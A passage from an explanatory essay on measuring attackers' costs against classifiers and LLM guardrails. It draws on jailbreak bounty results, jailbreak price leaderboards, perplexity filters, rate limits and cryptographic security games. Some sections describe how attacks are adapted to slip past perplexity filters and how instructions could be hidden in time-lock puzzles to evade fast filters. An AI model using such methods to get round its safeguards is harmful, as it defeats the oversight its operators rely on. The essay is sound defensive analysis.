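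They therefore tried adversarial training on payments and loans. Training against an attacker with a fixed budget did little to stop profit-seeking attackers on the loan data, and at one setting it increased their profit. It worked better to set a separate budget for each application, based on what the attacker stood to gain from it. Even when this training tolerated profits of up to $1 million, attacks succeeded 40% less often and accuracy didn't fall.

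Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that withstands attackers with those costs also withstands attackers who pay more. This is the condition from the start of the section, with prices in place of h. The condition also fails in the same way, since a cheaper source of cards would make the bound too high even if the classifier stayed the same.

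### Feature space and problem space

A fraudster can buy a new payment card, but many simulated attacks change numbers that may not correspond to anything real. The feature space contains the vectors that a model takes as input, and the problem space contains the objects that an attacker can change, such as files, network traffic or prompts. An altered vector often cannot be converted back into an object. For instance, a vector with 1,000 total bytes, 10 connections and 50 bytes per connection describes no possible traffic.

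Realistic attacks take longer to run, so developers would like to train models on unrealistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested on three tasks whether such training protects against realistic attacks, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For malware, the fastest unrealistic attack took 0.002 seconds per example. The realistic attack took 45 seconds, because it alters a working program and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

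For text, the unrealistic attack swapped characters ("pKorly executed comedy"), and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. A proofreading tool caught 87% of the successful character swaps and 7% of the successful synonym attacks. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the realistic attack also modified feature vectors, but it followed the rules that real traffic obeys.

The table gives each model's accuracy under the realistic attack.

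| Task and dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Text, film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, news articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
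| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples protected the botnet detector completely against this attack, helped the text classifiers a little and did almost nothing for the malware detector. For malware, training on examples from two other unrealistic attacks gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training. Using four times as many unrealistic examples did not improve the results further for text or malware, so generating them faster was no advantage for those tasks.

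Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attacks move an example. In the botnet data, both attacks mostly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port, and the directions in which they moved examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97. For malware, the average was only 0.39. The text attacks also moved examples in similar directions (0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets measured), but the synonym attack moved them to a wider range of places.

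The malware results also show how poorly distance can track effort. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far each attack moved a file's vector, then divided that by the distance to the nearest harmless file. One unrealistic attack took 36 seconds per example and had an average ratio of 0.02. The realistic attack took 45 seconds, a quarter longer, and had an average ratio of 42, about two thousand times as high. A few extreme files probably dominate that second average, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 629, apparently printed in the wrong row.

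For a guardrail, embeddings are the feature space and prompts are the problem space. The jailbreak detector with a contraction constraint, described in the section on certificates, was barely affected when an attack shifted its embeddings, but swapping tokens got most direct harmful requests past it. Developers who test only attacks on the embeddings can therefore overestimate how well a guardrail resists people who attack it through prompts.

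### Expert hours and bounties

The best evidence about effort comes from attempts to break working systems. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time (*The Attacker Moves Second*). In earlier tests with fixed or weak attacks, the reported attack success rate was near zero for most of these defences.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took an expert 10 minutes on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so the second model's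 safeguards slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

The first expert used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes do not include the work of discovering it. The second expert had to develop a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar one.

The time a jailbreak takes also depends on what the attacker wants and which model they use. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

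Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and responses for content about weapons, by paying outsiders to attack them. In the first programme, 183 people tried for two months to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. The reward was up to $15,000, but nobody succeeded. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), puts their effort at over 3,000 hours. In the paper of the same name, Sharma and colleagues (2025) estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate on participants' self-reported hours and warn that it may be too high.

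In a week-long public demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get an AI system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

None of these totals measures the time or money that the winning attack required. The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, and the winner may have spent only a small part of them. The prize money works out at about $15 per hour of all participants' time, which is probably less than it would cost to hire people with these skills. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants could check with an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company didn't update the classifiers during the week.

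*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of four versions of the system. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Reported time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
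| Single classifier for prompts and responses | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

The production version had the lowest rate, with one high-risk jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of work, and nobody found one that answered all eight questions. This is encouraging, but a single success is little to go on. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. (This assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't when people build on their own earlier work.)

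The result for the two-stage version depended on who tested it. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort.

Measuring an attack in hours also leaves out any loss in the quality of what the attacker gets. Two jailbreaks that worked against the earlier design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. In Kireev and colleagues' terms, a safeguard that forces attackers to use such methods lowers their gain and raises their cost.

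### The price of a jailbreak in dollars

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the price of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from a collection of mostly public techniques and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which cover cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon. The price is roughly the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They also tested 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance.

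| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Average cost to find one at random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

For cyberattacks alone, the price for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

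Comparing counts understates the effect of expert guidance, because the experts' set was half the size. With guidance, the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. If each combination costs about the same to test, the price per universal jailbreak would fall to roughly $5 for Grok and $11 for Gemini, plus the expert's time.

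A search that finds nothing can still support a lower bound on an attacker's cost. If 0.3% of the possible combinations were universal, 1,000 random picks would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The true share is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need more than 300 random picks on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of each pick gives a minimum cost for random search.

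That minimum doesn't apply to other search methods. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures reflect its own tools and are not market prices. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that led GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI's search failed to break, to help with cyberattacks. Comparing the models is still useful because all four faced the same search and the costs differed more than a hundredfold.

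An attacker can also reuse a universal jailbreak, which lowers the cost of each harmful answer. If an attacker spent $278 to find one and used it for 1,000 requests, the search would cost about 28 cents per request. A $14,000 search would cost $14 per request over the same number of requests, if the developer didn't block the jailbreak first.

### Counting computation

Computation is easier to compare across attacks than hours of human work, because it doesn't depend on a person's skill. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) count the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to get past a filter that blocks unnatural text.

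The filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Theirs is a very simple model, which records how often one token follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens. For a window of eight tokens, and so seven adjacent pairs, the perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7),

where each P is the probability of the second token in a pair given the first. If six pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is 1,000. The filter blocks text above 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text, so one very odd pair isn't enough to trigger it.

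The strongest attacks almost always failed against the filter at first. Boreiko and colleagues then changed them to pick only tokens that would pass. Averaged over ten models, the best attack then succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 89% without the filter.

They also compared their filter with an older kind that uses the attacked model's own perplexity. The table shows the best attack on Llama 2 with 50 harmful requests. The last two columns assume a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

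| Filter | Success rate | Median operations | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes | $0.19 |
| Token pairs | 62% | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes | $0.29 |
| Model's own perplexity | 62% | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes | $1.30 |

Both filters cut the success rate to 62%, but the older one made the attack take 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this creates a false sense of robustness, because testers with a fixed budget may use it up before the attack succeeds and conclude that the filter works. On these assumptions, the extra computation costs the attacker about a dollar, which would matter to few attackers except those who need thousands of separate jailbreaks.

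A stricter threshold had more effect. When the filter blocked 5% of ordinary text instead of 0.1%, the best attack's success rate rarely exceeded 25%. But honest users would notice if 5% of their messages were blocked. Even at the looser threshold, the filter blocked 29% of requests in German and 69% in Finnish, far more than in English.

### Charges that use up real resources

An operator can also make each attempt use up something the attacker has to replace, through rate limits, account bans or computational puzzles. These methods have very different results.

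Attackers can shorten the delay that a rate limit imposes by buying more accounts. Under a limit of 100 messages a day per account, one account would need more than five years to send the 198,000 attempts made in the test of Anthropic's production classifiers, while 100 accounts would need 20 days. If each account requires a phone number and an email address, at the $10 and $0.20 that Kireev and colleagues assume, the 100 accounts cost $1,020.

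Bans make accounts a running expense. If the operator closes an account after b flagged attempts and a new one costs a dollars, N flagged attempts cost about

aN/b

dollars. With a ban after 100 flags, 198,000 flagged attempts would cost about $20,000, and with a ban after 10 flags, about $200,000. Attackers who know what they're doing would need fewer attempts, and unflagged attempts cost them no accounts, so these figures are only illustrations. But the cost does grow with the number of failures, which is what a penalty on distance only appears to achieve.

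Bans can also do fairly little harm to honest users. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so someone who sends 2,000 messages a year would be flagged about once, and a ban after 10 flags would rarely affect them. A chemist or security researcher might reach 10 flags much sooner, so an operator would need a way for users to appeal.

To solve a computational puzzle, the user's device must find a number whose hash begins with k zeros in binary. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute but hard to control. The only known method is to keep guessing, which takes 2ᵏ tries on average, while the operator can check the answer with a single calculation. Here the work does grow exponentially, because each extra zero doubles the average number of tries.

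Attackers often have better hardware than honest users. At k = 30, the puzzle takes about a billion tries. If a phone makes 10 million tries a second, its owner waits 107 seconds for each message. If an attacker's graphics card makes 10 billion a second, each message takes 0.1 seconds, and all 198,000 attempts take about six hours. A puzzle hard enough to slow this attacker down would make the service unusable on a phone.

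These charges apply only to attempts that reach the operator. If the encoder and the threshold are public, an attacker can search on their own computer and send only the prompt that works. HyPE's developers ran a similar search with full knowledge of their detector. If those details are private, the attacker has to send queries to the operator, and each one risks a ban. An attacker using an open-weight model never has to contact the operator, and AISI notes that they can switch off any separate monitoring.

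Operators can also shorten the life of a jailbreak. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and updating the system when a weakness turns up. If a $14,000 jailbreak stops working after 100 requests instead of 1,000, finding it costs $140 per request instead of $14. Bounties help by giving people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them, although the reward is unlikely to interest someone who wants to build a weapon.

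### Why measured effort can fall

The successful attacks in these tests give only an upper bound on K, and the true minimum may be far lower. Kireev and colleagues could check this for payments, because there were few enough possible changes for an exhaustive search to find the cheapest attack. The attacks found by their ordinary search matched the minimum cost in the median case and cost 1.8 times as much on average, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. Nobody can search all possible prompts exhaustively, so the size of this gap is unknown for language models.

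Better search methods and cheaper computation lower the bound. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a similar attack may now take fewer hours than experts spent in earlier tests. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker only has to copy it. The bound can rise again when a developer fixes the weakness. A measurement therefore needs a date and a description of the attackers' skill, tools and access.

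Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. At $2 an hour each, 100 processors would cost $4,800 for the day. That would deter a fraudster who hopes to make $200 from one payment, but not one who could reuse the attack on a thousand payments.

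## How cryptography defines a security claim

The hours and dollars in the previous section are for attacks that people have tried. A cryptographic security claim covers every attack within stated limits. A robustness certificate does too, but it limits the size of a change, whereas a cryptographic claim limits the attacker's time, queries and chance of success.

### A game for encryption

In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced semantic security, which became the basic standard for encryption. A scheme meets it if seeing the ciphertext (the encrypted version of a message) gives an attacker with feasible computing resources almost no help in working out anything about the message. This includes partial information, so a scheme that hid a patient's name but revealed whether their test was positive would fail.

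Proofs usually rely on an equivalent game between a challenger, who runs the scheme, and an adversary. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length. The challenger flips a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext. The winning condition is a correct guess about which message it contains. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the adversary's advantage is

Adv = 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1.

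An adversary who is right 50% of the time has an advantage of 0, and one who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

The game exposes weaknesses that inspecting the ciphertexts would miss. Suppose a public-key scheme always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. The adversary can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext it was given, so its advantage is 1. This attack works even if the two ciphertexts differ in half their bits, as two random strings would.

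### Numbers for the adversary, and a reduction

Goldwasser and Micali considered adversaries whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. This keeps the theorems clean, but engineers can't use it to choose a key length. In the 1990s, Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and several colleagues developed concrete security, in which a scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if no adversary who computes for at most t steps and makes at most q queries has an advantage above ε.

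For example, an attacker who guesses a trillion keys per second would try about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ keys in a year. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance of finding it in that year is about 1 in 10¹⁹. The same attacker would try every possible 56-bit key in 20 hours.

That calculation covers only guessing, but the definition covers every adversary, and nobody can test them all. Cryptographers therefore use a reduction, a proof that any successful attack on the scheme would also solve a problem that people already believe to be hard.

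Some encryption schemes stretch a short key into a long, random-looking string and combine that string with the message bit by bit. If an adversary wins the encryption game against such a scheme 60% of the time, we can use that adversary to distinguish stretched strings from truly random ones. Given a string of unknown origin, we play the challenger, encrypt one of the adversary's two messages with the string, and check whether it guesses which one. The guess is right 60% of the time if the string came from a stretched key, but exactly 50% of the time if the string is truly random, because the ciphertext then contains no information about the message. Anyone who can win the encryption game can therefore distinguish the two kinds of string with about the same amount of computation, so if nobody can distinguish them, nobody can win the game.

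Some reductions give weaker guarantees than others. In 1996, Bellare and Rogaway studied a common way of signing documents with RSA, a public-key system. Its proof turned an adversary who makes q queries and forges a signature with probability ε into an algorithm that solves the underlying RSA problem with probability only about ε/q. If we assume that nobody can solve that problem with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, and the adversary makes 2³⁰ queries, the proof guarantees only that the probability of forgery is at most about 2⁻⁵⁰. They also designed another signature scheme, PSS, whose proof keeps the two probabilities almost equal.

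Nobody has published a reduction of this kind for a threshold on embedding distance. It would have to prove that any method of getting harmful text below the threshold also solves some hard problem. SCBE-AETHERMOORE's own review acknowledged that its penalty function involves no hardness assumption.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must be secure even if the enemy captures its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users must be able to change it at will. Cryptographers still follow this rule, so the adversary in a security game knows everything except the key.

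In an embedding-based guardrail, the design includes the encoder, the reference points, the penalty function and the threshold. Most have no key. Hiding the design can make an attacker send more queries, as the previous section described, but a single leak ends that protection for every user. An operator can replace a leaked key in seconds, but replacing a leaked encoder means training a new one and recalibrating the threshold.

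*HoloAegis* proposes replacing the guardrail's anchors periodically, which would make them a little like a key. But an attacker with similar example texts could compute similar anchors. To count as a key, the anchors would have to be hard to guess even for someone who knows exactly how the operator chooses them.

### How the price of an attack stays current

An RSA public key contains a number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who factors it can compute the private key. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. According to UC San Diego's *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*, the security of public-key systems relies on the belief that problems like this one are intractable. Researchers check that belief by factoring ever larger challenge numbers and reporting how much computation it took. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set the 2020 record, said in SciTechDaily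 that regular records are needed to update recommended key sizes.

The figures in the table come from Thome (2024), a talk given at NIST, and from reports on the two records of September 2026. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

| Challenge number | Size | Date | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 bits | December 2009 | 1,500 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | November 2019 | 1,000 core-years |
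| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,900 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | – |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | 30 GPU-years |

Factoring RSA-240 took fewer core-years than factoring the smaller RSA-768 had ten years earlier, because processors were faster and the software was better. Weis (2026) set the latest record with Anthropic's model Claude and announced it in *RSA-896*. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors and that the job took ten days. The job used thirty GPU-years, so about 1,100 processors ran at once. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $530,000, though *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the GPUs were idle anyway.

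These records don't threaten the keys in ordinary use, which have at least 2,048 bits. According to an estimate in *New RSA number factored*, a blog post on the 862-bit record, an RSA key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit key for a symmetric cipher (one that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt). A 2,048-bit RSA key is usually rated at 112 bits, so breaking one should take 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, times as much work.

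An attacker may also be able to win without solving the hard problem that people were focused on. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes an attack that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of larger ones in some uses. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that in November the agents further reduced the resources needed for such forgeries and also found a way to factor 1,024-bit keys with fewer resources. An attacker defeats a signature scheme by producing a forgery, so these attacks count in full even when the attacker never learns the private key.

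A single new attack can sharply reduce the estimated work needed to break a scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the middle one and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the largest. An ordinary attacker could now break the smallest version, but the other two are still impractical to break. Claude took about 60 hours to develop and check the attack.

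The old figures for HAWK were claims about how much work an attacker must do, so a better attack proved them wrong. The value of a penalty of exp(d²) depends only on d, so no jailbreak, however quick, could prove it wrong.

### Re-examining an assumption

The most closely watched re-examination of 2026 concerns lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on the hardness of problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these structured problems in quasi-polynomial time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^O(log n) when the number of structured components is fixed, where n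 is the size of each component.

Such a function grows much more slowly than an exponential one. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ when n doubles from 256 to 512, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the components larger therefore adds much less quantum security than cryptographers had believed.

But the attack's constants are so large that it needs vastly more computation than older attacks to break the actual standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they don't scale in the direction where the attack does best. The group expects the attack to improve, and recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured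 lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them.

On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster. All this took only weeks because the standards state the assumption they rely on, so cryptographers knew which problem to look at and which parameters to put into the new formula. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies have told the US government of other discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. Officials said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders can't revise their estimates while the details stay private.

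A reduction also gives no more assurance than the assumption behind it. A June post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) makes this criticism of a well-known 2012 paper that offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for a structured problem called ring-LWE. The proof assumes that certain problems on ideal lattices are hard, and the post argues that no expert would now advise relying on that assumption. If the assumption is false, the proof is still valid but gives no reason to trust ring-LWE.

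### A game for a guardrail

A claim about a guardrail can take the same form. First fix the guardrail, the model behind it, a list of harmful aims and a judge who is independent of the developers. The game then has four steps:

1. The challenger draws an aim from the list, such as obtaining a convincing phishing email, and gives it to the adversary with a full description of the guardrail.
2. The adversary works for at most time t and sends at most q queries. After each query, the adversary sees whether the guardrail accepted it and how the model responded.
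3. The adversary submits a final input x.
4. The adversary wins if the guardrail accepts x and the judge finds that the model's response serves the aim.

The guardrail is (t, q, ε)-secure if no adversary limited to time t and q queries wins with probability above ε. To win, the adversary has to find an input in both A and U, in the notation of the first section, and the judge decides what belongs in U. A developer might claim that nobody with 20 hours and 1,000 queries can win more than 2% of the time.

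The embedding affects only whether the guardrail accepts x. The encoder, metric, penalty and threshold are all part of the defence, and the winning condition is defined without them. If an operator replaced the whole embedding system with a list of banned words, the game would stay the same, so the results for the two defences would be directly comparable.

The security claim would be true but useless if the developer defined a win as getting a text far from the safe centre past the guardrail. The guardrail blocks all such texts, so no adversary could win.

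HyPE's developers played most of this game when they attacked their own detector. They had no independent judge, however, so nobody knows how many of the accepted prompts were wins for the attacker.

Semantic security compares what an attacker learns with the ciphertext to what they could learn without it. A similar baseline would also be useful for guardrails, because some harmful aims are easy to achieve with a search engine. If adversaries satisfy the judge 30% of the time without the model and 35% with it, the model has added five percentage points. A developer could report that difference as the adversary's advantage, along with the raw success rate.

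Testing can refute such a claim. If a team stays within the limits and wins 12 of 200 games, its true success rate is probably between 3% and 10%, which is above the claimed 2%. If the team wins none, the test hasn't refuted the claim, but another team might do better.

The lack of a proof shouldn't be held against guardrails alone, because AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, has no reduction to a famous hard problem either. People trust AES because cryptographers have attacked its public design for more than 25 years and know a good deal about how close they have come to breaking it. Ciphers like AES scramble data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin remains. In July, Anthropic reported a new attack on a reduced version that doesn't affect the full cipher. A guardrail could earn trust in a similar way, but its developers would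 need to publish the design and keep it fixed long enough for people to attack it.

### When the claim is about distance

Distance belongs in the winning condition when the defender promises to measure it. One example is property-preserving hashing, which Elette Boyle, Rio LaVigne and Vinod Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2018. A hash is a short summary of a long input. For Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ, anyone can use the hashes to check whether two inputs are at least some distance t apart without seeing the inputs.

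A simple way to summarize a 10,000-bit string is to keep the bits at 100 randomly chosen positions. If two strings differ in 1,000 places and whoever wrote them didn't know the chosen positions, the chance that their summaries match exactly is about 1 in 40,000. The method therefore works well on average, but an adversary who knows the positions can defeat it by leaving those 100 bits alone and changing the other 9,900. The summaries then match exactly, even though the strings differ in almost every position.

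A robust scheme must withstand that attack. The challenger picks the hash function and shows it to the adversary, who then chooses two inputs and wins if comparing their hashes gives the wrong answer about the distance. Since the hashes are shorter than the inputs, such pairs may exist, but the proof shows that finding one would require solving a hard problem.

Boyle and colleagues handled a version with a gap, in which the answer may be wrong for distances close to the threshold. Nils Fleischhacker and Mark Simkin removed the gap in 2021, using a less common assumption about certain algebraic groups. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) bases a scheme on standard lattice problems and proves that its hashes are close to the shortest possible. Anyone using this scheme can check whether the November results affect the lattices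 it relies on.

This guarantee provides a real link between distance and computation, but it ensures only that nobody can make the system misjudge a Hamming distance. If a reworded phishing request is close to a safe example, the hashes will correctly show that it is close. A robust hash suits a service that checks files against a list of known ones, where small differences in the data are what matter.

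Embeddings also need other metrics. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) presents a scheme for a directional version of the L1 distance, intended to counter adversarial changes to inputs. The scheme protects against only one of the two kinds of wrong answer, and the paper leaves a robust scheme for Euclidean distance to future work. Even this limited guarantee may therefore not be available yet for a guardrail that applies a Euclidean threshold to embeddings.

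*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Sanjam Garg and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning task in which computational hardness protects the classifier, though less strongly than a robustness certificate would. Small changes that fool the classifier exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find them, but one with realistic computing power couldn't without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

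Garg and colleagues got this result by modifying a natural learning problem, and they leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have the same protection. They also prove that any such gap between realistic and unlimited attackers requires a computationally hard problem. So if an embedding guardrail is hard to fool only because the search takes too long, it must rely on such a problem, and making the penalty steeper doesn't create one.

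An operator can sometimes change the attacker's task in a similar way. A bank's own software could attach a digital signature to every message it sends to the assistant, and the assistant could refuse unsigned messages on that channel. An attacker would then have to forge a signature or steal a key to get a false message accepted. This doesn't work for customers, who have to be able to type whatever they like.

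### When hardness helps the attacker

Cryptographic hardness can also work against a filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can be effective.

Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles. A sender can create such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation, and using more processors at once doesn't make it faster. An attacker could lock a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough time can open it and follow the instruction, but a filter that has to decide much sooner can't tell that the puzzle is there.

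The theorem applies to every fast filter, including every fast embedding guardrail, whatever metric or penalty function it uses. If such a guardrail accepts 99.9% of ordinary prompts, it must also accept very nearly 99.9% of the disguised ones. Otherwise its threshold would distinguish the two kinds, which the theorem rules out.

The assumptions are fairly demanding. Time-lock puzzles have to exist, ordinary prompts have to be varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and the filter has to be significantly faster than the model. The last condition fits embedding guardrails well, since speed is one of their main attractions. The weakest assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. They cite a flaw in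 Ethereum contracts that people had considered a theoretical edge case until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker can use. Another theorem covers filters that read the model's output. For any language model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The second model and the definition of harm are both artificial, so the theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

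Letting the filter rewrite prompts instead of just blocking them doesn't always help. Ball and colleagues connect this to watermarks, hidden marks in a text that survive editing. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to hide an instruction from a filter that can make only those edits.

The results leave several options open. A filter could be about as capable as the model it protects, but it would take about as much compute to run, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. A developer could inspect the model's internal activations, or train the model not to obey instructions it finds this way. A filter that uses little compute can still stop the attacks people mostly use. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come entirely from filters outside the model, and the theorems support that conclusion for a guarantee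 that covers every model and every attacker. An operator can't use the theorems to work out how often a particular guardrail will fail.

### Why no guardrail is perfect for every policy

Even with unlimited time, a guardrail can't enforce some policies exactly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and call a guard exact if it blocks all of them and passes everything else. They prove that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine, for every text, whether it is forbidden.

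If an exact guard exists, we can determine whether any text w is forbidden by trying prompts and random seeds one by one until the model produces w, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can have no exact guard. Any guard for such a policy must also make infinitely many mistakes, since a lookup table could correct a finite number.

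A ban on programs that ever delete a file is an undecidable policy. A program could run a long calculation and delete a file only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always predict whether a calculation will finish. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, and a simple program can enforce it exactly.

Amer and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out an exact guard for real chatbots. Real chatbots limit the length of their responses, which leaves a finite number of possible texts, and an exact guard exists in principle for any finite set. The theorem also sets no minimum on average error. For any distribution of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted, although no general method can construct it for every policy.

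Exact enforcement is also possible if the guard checks actions instead of text. No guard can always determine from a program's code whether it will delete a file, but a monitor can stop the program when it tries, provided that someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can intercept all of them. For an AI agent with access to a bank's systems, checking each transfer may therefore give a stronger guarantee than any check of the prompt that led to it.

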